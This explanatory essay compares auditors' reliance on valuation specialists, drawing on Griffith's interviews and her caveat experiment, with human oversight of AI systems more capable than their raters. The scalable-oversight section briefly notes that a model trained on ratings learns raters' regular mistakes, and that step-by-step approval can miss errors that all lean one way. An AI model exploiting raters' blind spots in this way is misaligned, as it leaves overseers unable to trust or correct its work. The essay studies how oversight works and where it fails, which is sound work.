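# What auditors' struggles to supervise specialists reveal about overseeing more capable AI

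## What auditors ask of specialists, and why supervising AI resembles it

In a financial audit, an outside accountant checks a company's yearly accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor examines them and signs an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. Most of what the auditor looks at, such as sales, wages and bank balances, falls within an accountant's training, but few accountants can price a patent, work out what a pension promise will cost over forty years or judge how much oil lies under a field. For such items the auditor uses the work of specialists, such as valuers, actuaries and engineers, and then has to decide whether that work is good enough to support the opinion.

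People who train AI systems face a similar difficulty when they grade answers from a model that knows more about the task than they do. Auditors have faced theirs for decades. Researchers have interviewed them and tested them in experiments, and regulators have reviewed their files, so there is a record of how generalists go wrong when supervising experts.

### What the auditor signs

The wording of the opinion hardly varies from company to company. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work, prescribes it in the standard *AS 3101*. A clean opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results. This claim is fairly modest, since managers remain responsible for the figures and the auditor examines evidence "on a test basis" rather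 than checking every transaction. The auditor therefore offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee.

"Material" means big enough to matter to someone who uses the accounts. Auditors set a sum of money for this, called materiality, near the start of the audit. If they find errors that together exceed it, the client (the company under audit, including its managers) has to correct the accounts or go without a clean opinion.

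An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank, but accounts now contain many figures that nobody can confirm this way. PCAOB staff explain in *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) that accounting rules increasingly call for estimates, above all of fair value, which is roughly the price an asset would fetch in a sale today. A brand, a private business or an unusual loan has no market price as a listed share does, so somebody has to build a model based on judgments about the future. The result is a complex estimate, as are insurance reserves, pension obligations and the cost of cleaning up polluted land.

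### A small valuation, worked through

Goodwill is the standard example. When one company buys another for more than its separate assets are worth, the buyer records the excess as an asset called goodwill. If the purchase later disappoints, the buyer has to write the goodwill down. *FASB drops Step 2 from goodwill impairment test* (2017), from the accounting news site IAS Plus, describes the US impairment test, in which the buyer compares the business unit's fair value with its book value (its value in the accounts) and records any shortfall as a loss, up to the full amount of the goodwill. International rules use a related figure, the "recoverable amount", instead of fair value, as the accounting firm Deloitte notes in *FASB Eliminates Step 2 From the Goodwill Impairment Test*.

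Take an invented unit with a book value of $95 million, of which $30 million is goodwill. It has no market price, so the client estimates one with a discounted cash flow valuation. The client first forecasts the cash that the unit will bring in: say $8 million next year, growing by 2% a year after that without end. It then marks down each year's cash, because money that arrives later is worth less today and may not arrive at all. The discount rate sets the size of the markdown. At 10%, next year's $8 million is worth 8 ÷ 1.10, or about $7.3 million, today. The $8.16 million of the year after is worth 8.16 ÷ 1.10², or about $6.7 million. With steady growth the whole endless series adds up to a short formula:

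value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Here that gives 8 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $100 million. This fair value exceeds book value, so the client records no loss. Small changes in the two rates would reverse that result.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Fair value | Loss to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $100.0 million | none |
| 11% | 2% | $88.9 million | $6.1 million |
| 10% | 1% | $88.9 million | $6.1 million |
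| 11% | 1% | $80.0 million | $15.0 million |

Suppose the auditor has set materiality at $3 million. If the right discount rate was 11% and the client used 10%, the accounts omit a loss of twice that amount. But nobody can look up the right rate. Like the growth rate, it is an assumption that somebody has to justify using interest rates, comparable companies and a view of how risky the business is. A careful valuer would probably accept a reasonable range of rates rather than name one. If that range runs from 10% to 11%, the fair value could vary by $11.1 million, nearly four times materiality. The auditor then has to ask whether the client had good grounds for choosing the end of the range that produces no loss, rather than whether the client's number is true.

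### Two kinds of specialist

The PCAOB defines a specialist as any person or firm with special skill in a field other than accounting or auditing. A specialist's role depends on who brought them in. The client's specialist helps produce the figures. In the example, this is the valuation firm that the client hires to arrive at the $100 million. The audit firm's specialist helps check the figures, for instance by reviewing the valuation firm's discount rate. Either specialist may be an employee or an outside contractor.

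A company's specialist and an audit firm's specialist work under different pressures. PCAOB staff give the example of an engineer who estimates an oil company's reserves, reports to its chief financial officer and draws much of their pay from a bonus tied to company earnings. The auditor should seek stronger evidence before relying on that engineer than before relying on an actuary from a respected firm who has many clients and no other tie to the company. The auditor must test the company data the specialist used and evaluate the methods and significant assumptions, but even for the engineer's work does not have to repeat it or check it against every technical rule of the field. The audit firm's own specialist is free of the client's influence but answers to the audit team, which creates other problems.

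### Responsible for work one cannot redo

An auditor who uses an expert still has "sole responsibility" for the audit opinion under *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)*, issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator. A clean British audit report does not mention the audit firm's expert unless a law requires it. The auditor may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence only after judging the expert's work adequate, which includes judging whether the important assumptions and methods are reasonable.

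That last condition is hard to meet because judging whether a discount rate is reasonable takes some of the skill that the auditor called in the specialist to supply. PCAOB staff concede that a specialist's work "often is not entirely transparent to the auditor", who may have neither full access to it nor the knowledge to follow it. For *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, a 2014 doctoral dissertation, Griffith interviewed 28 auditors with long experience of valuation specialists and reached the same view. Auditors are responsible for judgments that rest on work they can't review the way they review the rest of the audit file.

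In the goodwill example, the auditor can still compare the $8 million forecast with the budget that the client's board approved, look up how earlier forecasts turned out, ask about the valuer's qualifications, and notice if the valuation assumes growth while the sales department is planning cuts. These checks catch bad data and inconsistencies, but they are much less useful for judging whether 10% was the right rate.

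### The same problem with an AI system

AI researchers call their version of the problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the situation in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. A model produces text, computer code or actions. People rate this output, and developers use the ratings to train the model further, so the model learns the mistakes that raters make regularly. AISI assumes that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. It also assumes that each output is in fact good or bad, and that someone could in principle find out which, even if the rater can't tell at the time. AISI's example is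 a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Like other people, raters also have limited attention, odd prior beliefs and flawed reasoning.

An auditor reviewing a specialist's valuation is in much the same position as a rater judging an AI's code. Both know less than whoever did the work, and a confident, tidy product can be wrong in ways they cannot detect.

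An AI system can resemble either of two specialists in an audit. A model whose output people must approve resembles the client's specialist, because it produced the work that needs checking. AISI also considers giving raters other AI systems as assistants, and such an assistant resembles the specialist the audit firm brings in. Griffith's interviews mainly concern valuation specialists on the audit firm's side, so they bear most directly on how people treat an AI adviser. Applying them to how people would judge the stronger model itself takes a further inference.

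Scalable oversight methods are meant to break a judgment that is too hard for a person into easier ones that a person can make reliably. For example, an assistant may point out possible flaws, or two strong models may argue opposite sides before a human judge, who decides which answer is right. AISI wants researchers to test such methods on real people, and suggests that human volunteers play the AI's part where models are not yet capable enough. Several teams have already run experiments with human judges.

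### Three different failures

A supervisor who knows less than the expert can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance), discounting correct advice (under-reliance), or altering the expert's work until it fits the supervisor's own view.

The goodwill example shows how these differ. Suppose the audit firm has its own valuer check the client's 10% discount rate. If the valuer mistakenly approves the rate and the auditor accepts that conclusion, that is over-reliance. If the valuer correctly argues for 11% but the auditor thinks this is too cautious and keeps the 10%, that is under-reliance. In a third case, the valuer approves the 10% but adds a caveat that 2% growth looks hard to reach, and the auditor deletes the caveat from the memo before filing because it seems minor.

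In each case the client's $100 million stays in the accounts, so nobody can tell from the accounts alone which failure took place. But the failures need different remedies. Telling auditors to challenge specialists harder should reduce over-reliance, but it could easily make under-reliance worse. Changing how much auditors trust specialists doesn't do much about the deleted caveat, and its deletion will also make the valuer seem to have had no doubts to anyone who opens the file later.

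Griffith found signs of both under-reliance and alteration. Some of the auditors she interviewed saw caveats as specialists' attempts to limit their own responsibility, and discounted or ignored them. Auditors also often edited specialists' work and removed material they considered extraneous, so that it agreed with the rest of the file. Some of that material may really have been irrelevant, but the auditors deciding this understood the subject less than the specialists did. Bauer, Estep and Griffith, in *Specialists’ Evidence Evaluation and Judgments in Audits*, treat the habit as a form of intrusion, in which auditors may add their own memos to the specialist's part of the file or bring the specialist's work into line with the team's results.

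AISI asks whether raters with an AI assistant tend to ignore its help or to "follow it slavishly", which are the first two failures. AISI's list of open questions does not include the third.

Deference here means accepting a judgment because of who made it. An auditor who defers to a valuer without weighing the reasons will still be right whenever the valuer is right. Deference becomes over-reliance only when the valuer is wrong, so an observer has to know the correct answer to tell the two apart. Experimenters can make sure they know it by planting an error in the materials, but interviewers usually can't.

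### How often auditors use specialists

Specialists are now routine in large audits. In *Auditors' Use of In-House Specialists*, Zimmerman, Barr-Pulliam and colleagues studied PCAOB inspection data from 2006 to 2018 and found that audit firms increasingly used specialists from their own staff, especially for large clients and complex estimates. The working-paper version, *What Are the Determinants and Consequences of Auditor's Use of In-House Specialists?*, reports a rise from 50% to 90% of audits by firms in the global networks. Bauer and colleagues give a figure of 94% of inspected audits for 2018 but do not explain how they counted.

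In *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018), the PCAOB looked at 274 audits it had inspected in 2015, all by US firms in the six largest networks. Auditors used at least one in-house specialist in about 85% of them, and an average of four to five specialists worked on each of those audits. In 2017, 61% of large US firms' audits had a specialist on the audit firm's side. The 2017 data covered only particular focus areas within each audit, so the lower figure doesn't show a fall. All these percentages are probably higher than for audits in general, because the PCAOB mostly picks audits to inspect by risk, and risky audits tend to be complicated.

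In 81% of the audits by smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2017, the auditor used no specialist's work, neither the client's nor the firm's own. New US requirements on specialists took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020. PCAOB staff reported in *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022) that the chance of an auditor using an in-house specialist had risen by 4.8 percentage points since then, and that smaller firms accounted for the increase. The staff did not claim that the new requirements caused the increase, since other rules and the economy were changing at the same time.

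## What auditors said they do with specialists' work

The most detailed account of what audit teams do with a valuer's memo, which inspectors' counts of specialist use don't show, comes from the interviews in Griffith's 2014 thesis. She interviewed 15 audit partners and 13 managers by phone in May and June 2012, for 46 minutes on average. Eighteen worked for the Big Four, the largest accounting networks, and ten for two smaller national firms. Each interview began with the person's most recent job involving a valuation specialist, which made it harder to choose a favourite example. Griffith and a second coder then categorised the statements in the transcripts, and agreed on 88% of them before discussing the rest.

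Twenty-two of the 28 auditors used only specialists employed by their own firm, so the interviews are mostly about in-house specialists. The US standard on specialists at the time covered only outside ones. Auditors applied its rules to in-house specialists too, and worked out the rest for themselves.

In 2015, 14 valuation specialists at audit firms gave their views in shorter interviews. They averaged nearly 14 years of valuation experience and about six months of auditing experience. Griffith (2020), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, builds a theory from both sets of interviews. The figures for the specialists come from Griffith and Hammersley (2019), *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, a draft paper based on the same 42 interviews.

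### Calling a specialist and dividing the work

When deciding whether to call a specialist, all 28 auditors considered both the client and the account, including the account's size, its risk and the complexity of the model behind it. Four were more likely to call one when the client had not hired an outside valuer. Eleven reasoned the opposite, that if the client needed a valuer, they needed a specialist too. Interviewees also called specialists more readily for clients they expected to struggle with the estimate. Griffith worries that auditors who think too highly of a client will plan for too little help.

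Half the interviewees mentioned their firms' rules on when to use a specialist. One firm required a specialist if halving the value of the client's hard-to-price investments would change its pre-tax profit by more than materiality. Eleven asked a specialist whether they needed one. This is sensible, because it takes some knowledge of valuation to see that a valuation is difficult. Teams that don't ask may find out late that they need a specialist. One specialist told Griffith and Hammersley about auditors who discovered near the deadline that an item needed valuing. Another described arriving at the very end, after the auditors had assumed they could manage alone and a second reviewer had disagreed.

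Once a specialist was involved, auditors and specialists divided the work roughly by who knew more. The shares below are of statements in the interviews, not of audits. The remainder in each row is work that both sides shared or that the interviewee assigned to neither.

| Task | Specialist | Audit team | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the valuation method | 93% | 2% | 54 |
| Evaluate the discount rate and related inputs | 98% | 2% | 44 |
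| Evaluate market comparisons | 91% | 9% | 43 |
| Evaluate the client's own forecasts | 33% | 65% | 49 |
| Conclude that an input is in a reasonable range | 88% | 12% | 17 |
| Conclude on whether the accounts are materially misstated | 0% | 90% | 10 |

In the goodwill example, the audit firm's valuer would test the 10% discount rate and the audit team would test the $8 million cash forecast, since the team knows the client's business better. The 2% growth rate could go to either, because interviewees gave industry growth figures to specialists and the client's own projections mostly to the team. But the value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so someone who judges only one of those rates can't say much about the result.

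The specialists' conclusions on single inputs could also be very loose. One manager, who audited real estate, gave the example of a specialist who accepts any discount rate from 5% to 15%. For the goodwill unit, with 2% growth, that range would allow any value from $61.5 million to $266.7 million. The client would have to write off all $30 million of goodwill at the lowest value and none at the highest. The team has to decide how much to rely on such an approval. It also has to notice whether the client's rates are always at the end of the range that suits the client, because a specialist who sees only one or two estimates cannot know this.

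### What the team passes on

Specialists often communicate with the client only through the auditors. One partner sent the specialist the client's valuation report only "after I went through a few drafts". Auditors also filtered the specialists' questions to the client. Another partner regarded this as part of client service, because there was no point in getting a client "all fired up if we already know the answer".

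According to the thesis, 27 of the 28 auditors described how information moved between client, team and specialist. Griffith and Hammersley relabel the 110 statements behind that count as "filtering". That is a stronger claim, and the 27 may well include auditors who only explained who sends what to whom. The specialists' accounts do support the general picture, since 11 of the 14 described the auditors as their go-between with clients.

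Auditors limited what specialists saw to be efficient, and a valuer who charges by the hour probably shouldn't read every draft. But this means the team has to judge which parts of a valuation matter before the person who understands valuation has seen them. A specialist who sees only what the team selected is also more likely to agree with the team, in which case nobody needs to edit the memo later.

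### How the team reads the memo

The specialist sums up the work in a memo, which the team puts in the audit file. Eighteen interviewees said that specialists include caveats. Twelve of these mentioned items that the specialist had left for the team to test, as agreed at the planning stage, and eleven mentioned suggestions for improving the client's process. Only five mentioned reservations about an input, such as a note that growth runs at 3% for five years and then jumps to 20%. If that mix is typical, an auditor who skims caveats is usually skimming housekeeping, and may skim a real warning out of habit. (Griffith later ran an experiment on when auditors discount such warnings.)

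Sixteen of the 28 auditors said they reviewed the specialist's memo to get a general understanding of the work, but they were vague about how they did this. One partner said they were not there to challenge the specialist's expertise and asked only, "does it make sense to me, what they did". Interviewees were more confident about judging whether the file held enough evidence (14 mentioned this) and whether the memo agreed with the rest of the file (11), which an accountant can do without knowing any valuation.

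Ten of the 28 described relying on specialists' work without extensive review. Some thought the team lacked the expertise to do more. Others pointed out that many estimates have such a wide range that the team's review would be too imprecise to help. The count covers people who described such cases, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

Griffith also reports that interviewees named 107 items when describing the review of specialists' work and 234 when describing the further steps that complete the audit. She takes this as a sign that review is less prominent in their minds. But 76 of the 234 items concern differences between the specialist's findings and the client's figures, and 62 concern limitations and loose ends in the specialist's work. Many people would call both of these review, which weakens the comparison. The counts also don't measure how much time auditors spend on each activity.

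When the specialist and the client disagreed, the team usually asked the client for more information. Often this settled the matter, because the specialist had lacked some fact. In other cases the two had used different but acceptable methods, or the gap was too small to matter. One manager complained of specialists who would keep working on a difference of $100,000 when materiality was $5 million. The complaint is fair for a single difference, but Griffith worries that auditors get used to dismissing small differences and may not consider what several of them mean together.

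### Editing the memo

Twenty-four of the 28 said that the audit team edits and finalises the specialist's memo. Much of this is harmless. Teams add references to their own work, for example where the memo notes that the specialist did not check the revenue forecast. They also fix wording. One manager described telling specialists how the team read a sentence and hearing that they had meant something else entirely.

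More troubling, teams deleted passages that went beyond the specialist's assigned task or contradicted something elsewhere in the file. One manager would not want a specialist to write about the outlook for the business if the team had documented a different expectation. According to Griffith and Hammersley, the same manager had removed material on the client's cost of capital because it did not fit the team's account of the business. The discount rate is built from the cost of capital, so this was the specialist's own subject. Another manager expected the memo's conclusions to match the team's exactly.

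The main reason for the deletions was fear of inspection. PCAOB inspectors read the file, and two conflicting forecasts in it could lead them to ask why the partner signed. A manager at one firm said it never allowed suggestions for the client in a final conclusion, because they leave questions open. Auditors there could put the suggestions in a separate letter to the client.

If the audit team removes a specialist's caveats from the file, next year's team can't learn from it what worried the specialist. This matters for goodwill because clients test it every year. Suppose the team has deleted the valuer's caveat about 2% growth, and growth then comes in at 1%. Next year's team will see that the client missed its forecast but not that an expert had expected this, so it will have less reason to press the client on the new forecast. If a different valuer takes over, the doubt may be lost altogether.

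### Dependence and authority

Griffith explains these habits using the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea of an expert system, which is a body of experts, rules and services that people rely on without understanding how it works. Medicine is one example. People gain or lose trust in such a system mainly by dealing with individual experts, so an auditor's view of valuation depends a good deal on the last valuer they worked with.

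Investors rely on auditors in the same way that auditors rely on specialists, so auditors must depend on other experts to remain experts themselves. Smith-Lacroix, Durocher and Gendron (2012), in *The erosion of jurisdiction*, had already argued from interviews with Canadian accountants that fair values make it harder for auditors to feel, or be, in control of their own expertise. On Griffith's reading, auditors help to keep that control by editing the specialist's memo, controlling access to the client and reaching the final conclusion themselves. As a result, they tend to make the specialist's work conform to the audit team's existing view.

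The 2020 paper adds a theory of how professions compete for territory. Griffith describes auditors as defending their territory and specialists as not contesting it, and concludes that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight".

The interviewees mostly took the specialist's word on technical inputs like the discount rate, but overrode the specialist on the client's prospects, on what was material and on what belonged in the file. They also wanted the specialist's agreement at the end, and sometimes struggled to get it, so the specialist's opinion seems to have counted for something. This behaviour is hard to describe as either deference or distrust. A single measure of how far auditors trust specialists would miss that the same auditor can accept the 10% discount rate without much thought and strike out the doubt about growth a page later.

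Some of the changes that make specialists' work conform to the audit team's view may be corrections, since the team knows the client better and specialists do spend time on trivial differences. None of Griffith's counts measures conformity directly. She infers it from the editing, the filtering and the dismissed caveats, and her interviews can't show how often the team's version was worse.

### The specialists' side

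The 14 specialists mostly confirm that auditors have the last word. Thirteen told Griffith and Hammersley that they leave decisions about disagreements to the audit team. But of the 27 statements behind that figure, 17 were about disputes with the client and only three were clearly about disputes with the auditors, so it may overstate how readily specialists give in to auditors. Nine also described working towards an agreement with the team, and half had at some point held a different view from the team's.

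Nine specialists described having very little contact with the audit team at some stage, usually near the end of the audit, when the team finalises the memo. Six complained that neither firms nor regulators gave them enough guidance on how to do valuation work for an audit, and five worried about what inspectors would accept. None of the 28 auditors raised either problem.

*How Valuation Specialists Influence Fair Value Measurements* (Barr-Pulliam, Joe and colleagues, 2023) gives a less passive picture. The draft paper is based on interviews with 20 specialists at audit firms in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. These specialists value complex financial instruments, both to check figures for their own firm's auditors and to prepare figures for companies the firm does not audit. Preparing figures pays better and carries more prestige. When specialists check figures, the auditors set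 the scope of the work and therefore the fee.

Some of these specialists adjust their work to suit the auditors before handing it over. Auditors prefer not to find a material difference from the client's figure. A specialist who builds an independent estimate has many inputs to choose, and some specialists told Barr-Pulliam and colleagues that they stretch those inputs until the difference is no longer material. An unedited memo is therefore not a reliable sign of independence, and an independent estimate is not necessarily the tougher check, because the specialist may already have adjusted the work in ways that neither the file nor the accounts would show.

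Others push back by trying to teach auditors some valuation, or by refusing outright to do what the auditor wants. An earlier version of the study, *How Does Accountability and Role Drive Valuation Specialists’ Determination of Fair Value?*, mentions specialists who will not deliver a report for the audit file with an amount different from the one they calculated. That fits badly with Griffith's one-sided competition. Barr-Pulliam, Joe and colleagues (2020), in *The Auditor-Valuation Specialist Coopetitive Alliance in the Fair Value Audit*, treat the relationship as both cooperation and competition, which seems closer to what the 20 people in this study described. These 20 people specialise in unusually difficult instruments, though, and may have more room to refuse than a valuer who reviews goodwill models.

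### How far to trust the interviews

These findings all rest on what auditors said about their own work. Griffith had no access to the memos, so nobody outside the firms knows what the deleted sentences said. People usually play down conduct that makes them look bad, but the auditors seem to have regarded editing as good practice and talked about it freely, which makes the figure of 24 out of 28 fairly believable. The counts for some practices may be too low, because she asked open questions and did not take everyone through a checklist. An auditor who never mentioned relying on a specialist without much review may still do it.

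These counts come from a narrow sample. Contacts at the firms found the 28 interviewees, who were all partners or managers, and 18 of them came from the Big Four. The sample included no small firms and no seniors, the rank below manager, although 17 interviewees said seniors also help to review specialists' work and finish the audit.

The interviews also predate the new US requirements on specialists. Before anyone had worked under the new rules, Griffith and Hammersley expected them to change little, partly because the rules do not address the editing of memos.

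Griffith and Hammersley cite interviews in Norway by Kjellevold (2019), who found that auditors, and even the specialists on their side, often struggle to understand valuations by the client's specialists. They also note that how much auditors alter specialists' work seems to vary with the type of specialist, so the findings on valuers may not hold for others, such as tax or computer experts.

The New Century case shows that a warning can stay on record and still be ignored. *Auditors* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2017) recounts that in-house specialists at the accounting firm KPMG documented problems at New Century Financial, a mortgage company. The audit partner ignored the warning and let the company file its accounts without fixing the problems.

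The best evidence against "comfort, but not insight" comes from two field studies that Griffith and Hammersley summarise, by Cannon and Bedard (2017) and by Glover, Taylor and Wu (2017). Both found that auditors proposed more corrections to clients' estimates when they used valuation specialists. If specialists supplied only comfort, using them should make little difference to the numbers. But Cannon and Bedard also found that auditors call specialists for riskier estimates, which are more likely to need correcting whoever checks them. We therefore can't tell from these studies how many of the corrections were due to the specialists.

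## An experiment on assumptions that are biased only in combination

The interviews suggest that audit teams often skim a specialist's caveats, but the interviews can't show whether a caveat affects auditors' judgments. In an experiment for the second half of her thesis, Griffith compared how 78 senior auditors from three of the Big Four firms judged the same valuation with and without a caveat. They had 3.7 years of experience on average and had used a discounted cash flow model on about two audits each.

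She chose an estimate whose bias is hard to detect by checking each assumption separately. Her thesis gives the example of a retailer that forecasts higher revenue because it will open new stores, and lower costs because it will cut sales staff. The retailer's plans support each forecast, but the new stores will need sales staff. An auditor who checks revenue and costs separately may well accept both. Many auditors seem to work this way. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous interviewed 24 very experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, and found that they mostly verify the client's estimate one element at a time.

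Unlike the retailer's assumptions, those in the experiment don't contradict each other. Each is acceptable on its own, but most lean in the client's favor.

### Five reasonable assumptions

The participants audited Black Bear Electronics, a fictional manufacturer with $280 million of goodwill from buying a competitor in 2008. The client estimated the fair value of the business at $670 million. This was $80 million more than its book value of $590 million, so the client passed the goodwill test and recorded no loss. Materiality was $24 million.

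Five assumptions supported the $670 million. The audit team had already tested the forecasts of revenue, operating expenses and capital expenditure, and the audit firm's in-house valuation specialist had tested the discount rate and the long-term growth rate. They had set a reasonable range for each assumption, found the client's figure inside it, and calculated how a small correction would change the value. For the three forecasts, the table shows the client's figure and the range for the first of five years.

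| Assumption | Client's figure | Reasonable range | Correction tested | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,250 million | $1,214–1,261 million | 0.5% lower each year | $39.1 million |
| Operating expenses | $1,120 million | $1,105–1,160 million | 0.5% higher each year | $36.4 million |
| Capital expenditure | $20 million | $18–21 million | $1 million higher each year | $8.9 million |
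| Discount rate | 13.0% | 12.6–14.6% | 13.15%, the industry average | $10.7 million |
| Long-term growth | 2.0% | 1.6–2.1% | 1.85%, the middle of the range | $6.7 million |

Capital expenditure sits near the middle of its range over the five years. The other four assumptions all lean towards a higher value.

No single correction comes close to $80 million. Correcting revenue, the largest item, still leaves the fair value $40.9 million above book value. Correcting revenue and operating expenses together takes off $75.5 million, and Black Bear still passes, by $4.5 million. But adding either of the specialist's rates tips the result. With the growth rate the total is $82.2 million and with the discount rate it is $86.2 million, so the value falls below $590 million and the client fails the test. (Adding the effects up is a slight simplification, because a change in the rates matters a little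 less once the forecast cash is lower, but the client still fails.)

The team's two aggressive forecasts are not enough on their own to fail the test, and the specialist's two rates, worth $17.4 million together, fall far short. Someone has to combine the team's work with the specialist's to see the bias. A person who approves an AI system's work step by step faces the same problem if small errors in the steps all push the answer in the same direction.

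The corrections in the case are also small. Lowering revenue by 0.5% still leaves it in the upper half of the team's range. Moving it to the middle would mean a cut of about 1%, which by a rough calculation would take off around $80 million, the whole margin. Moving the discount rate to the middle of the specialist's range, 13.6%, would take off about $41 million instead of $10.7 million. The client's forecast of operating expenses had missed by between 2.4% and 2.8% in each of the past three years, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the team tested an error of only 0.5%. The individual biases therefore go undetected partly because the sensitivity tests use such small changes. When a participant asked whether the tested changes were big enough, Griffith counted that as a valid concern.

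An audit partner and a senior manager with long experience of goodwill reviewed the case for her, and both saw the pattern as a strong sign of a possible misstatement, which is weaker than a known error. With all four aggressive assumptions corrected as in the table, the value falls $12.9 million short of book value. That is about half of materiality, but large compared with Black Bear's net income of $17 million. Under the two-step rules then in force, a second calculation determined the size of any loss, so the loss could have been much larger. An auditor could reasonably have wanted more evidence before asking for an adjustment.

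### The caveat and the preparer

Half the participants received a version of the specialist's memo that ended with a one-sentence caveat that the discount rate and the growth rate both fell at the aggressive ends of the specialist's ranges, meaning the ends that increase fair value. The specialist still concluded that each rate appeared reasonable. The caveat added no new facts, because both versions of the memo gave the ranges and the client's rates, and a careful reader could work out the same thing from them.

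Griffith also varied who had prepared the client's estimate. For some participants it was an employee of the client, and for others an outside valuer the client had hired. All participants read the same, rather impressive description of the preparer's qualifications. After finishing the case and putting it away, they rated the preparer's expertise and objectivity, each from 0 to 10. Griffith added the two ratings to get a credibility score and split the participants at the median of 12 into low- and high-credibility groups.

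This credibility is that of whoever prepared the client's number, not of the audit firm's specialist who wrote the caveat. Griffith assigned the caveat and the type of preparer at random, but she only measured credibility, since participants formed their own opinion of the preparer. Some auditors trust outside valuers more than the client's employees, while others trust employees more because they have found that only sophisticated clients do their own valuations. Participants rated outsiders slightly more credible on average, 12.1 against 10.6, with a wide spread in both groups.

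Her prediction came from research on persuasion, according to which people examine the evidence for a claim closely only if they have a reason to and the task isn't too hard. Doubts about the preparer give the auditor a reason, and a caveat makes the task easier by showing which way the assumptions lean. Griffith therefore expected the caveat to help auditors who already doubted the preparer and to do little for the rest.

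### What the auditors decided

Participants rated how likely the fair value was to be fairly stated and decided whether to recommend that the client adjust it. They then listed their concerns and rated how biased the estimate was. The percentages below are based on 76 people, excluding a few who left questions blank.

| | Caveat, low credibility | No caveat, low credibility | No caveat, high credibility | Caveat, high credibility |
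|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an adjustment | 55% (11 of 20) | 39% (7 of 18) | 22% (5 of 23) | 13% (2 of 15) |
| Likelihood that the value is fairly stated (0–10) | 4.55 | 5.53 | 6.12 | 7.00 |
| Valid concerns listed | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.40 | 1.62 |
| Bias seen in the estimate (0–10) | 6.09 | 5.91 | 5.71 | 5.62 |

The auditors who received the caveat and doubted the preparer were the most critical on every measure, as Griffith predicted. They differed clearly from the other three groups combined, except in how much bias they saw. But that comparison mixes the effects of the caveat and the preparer's credibility, and credibility accounts for most of the difference. Among auditors with a low opinion of the preparer, 47% recommended an adjustment, compared with 18% of those with a high opinion.

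The effect of the caveat is much less certain. Among auditors who doubted the preparer, 39% recommended an adjustment without the caveat and 55% with it, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). The two groups had only 18 and 20 people, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of nearly 50. The rise in valid concerns from 2.86 to 3.28 isn't significant either.

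The reasonableness ratings are better evidence that the caveat mattered. Its effect on them depended significantly on the preparer's credibility (p = 0.03). Among auditors who doubted the preparer, the caveat lowered the rating by about one point, though this effect alone narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (one-tailed p = 0.051). Among auditors who trusted the preparer, ratings were nearly one point higher with the caveat. Griffith describes these auditors as discounting the caveat, but discounting it should leave the rating unchanged. Perhaps a memo that raises a doubt and still approves the rates reassures a reader already inclined to trust the client. With 16 and 23 people in those groups, the increase may also be chance, in which case credibility changes the caveat's effect less than these results suggest.

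### Seeing bias without acting on it

Griffith had not expected the bias ratings. All four groups rated the bias in the estimate at about 6 out of 10, with no significant differences between them. Auditors who recommended an adjustment only 13% of the time saw about as much bias as those who recommended one 55% of the time. Griffith concludes that recognising bias may be necessary for acting on it but is not sufficient.

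If so, training auditors to spot aggressive assumptions would not solve the problem alone. These auditors could evidently say that the client leaned towards a high value, but many of them did not work out that these leanings together meant a failed test, or did not treat this as a reason to ask for a change.

However, participants rated management bias last, after they had judged the value and listed their concerns. Being asked to rate bias suggests that there is some, and a person who had not thought about it could easily choose the middle of the scale. The similar ratings therefore don't prove that all the auditors had noticed the bias when they made their decision.

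A surprise memory test gives some idea of what the auditors had been thinking about. With the case put away, they wrote down the information that had mattered to their decision, and two coders counted the items that went beyond the text, such as an inference from several facts. Auditors with the caveat and a low opinion of the preparer wrote 1.65 such items on average, against 0.63 to 0.88 in the other groups. These differences are significant, including the one from auditors who doubted the preparer but had no caveat. All the groups recalled about four items, so they differed in how much they had connected the facts, not in how much they remembered. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the caveat changed how people thought, though the typical auditor in the highest-scoring group still made only one or two inferences about a case with five linked assumptions.

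### Did credibility cause the difference?

Participants rated the preparer's credibility after judging the estimate, so a low rating may have been a result of doubting the estimate rather than a cause. Someone who had decided that $670 million was too high might then have thought less of the person who produced it.

Griffith considered whether judging the estimate harshly had lowered the credibility scores. If it had, she argued, the caveat should have lowered them too, but average credibility was about the same with the caveat (11.1) as without it (11.6). However, the caveat also barely changed the average judgment of the estimate, which was 5.6 with it and 5.9 without. The scores would therefore have changed little even if harsh judgments did lower them, so the check can't rule much out. She also found no link between credibility scores and experience or effort, which makes it less likely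 that the low-credibility group contained better auditors.

Comparing types of preparer is cleaner because she assigned the type. When she replaced measured credibility with preparer type, treating the client's employee as the less credible source, the caveat still led to more inferences and more valid concerns in the predicted group. But it no longer had the predicted effect on reasonableness ratings or adjustments. Preparer type may just be a poor stand-in for credibility, given how much opinions varied. Still, the experiment leaves open whether distrust of the preparer makes a caveat effective in those ratings and adjustments, the decisions that matter most.

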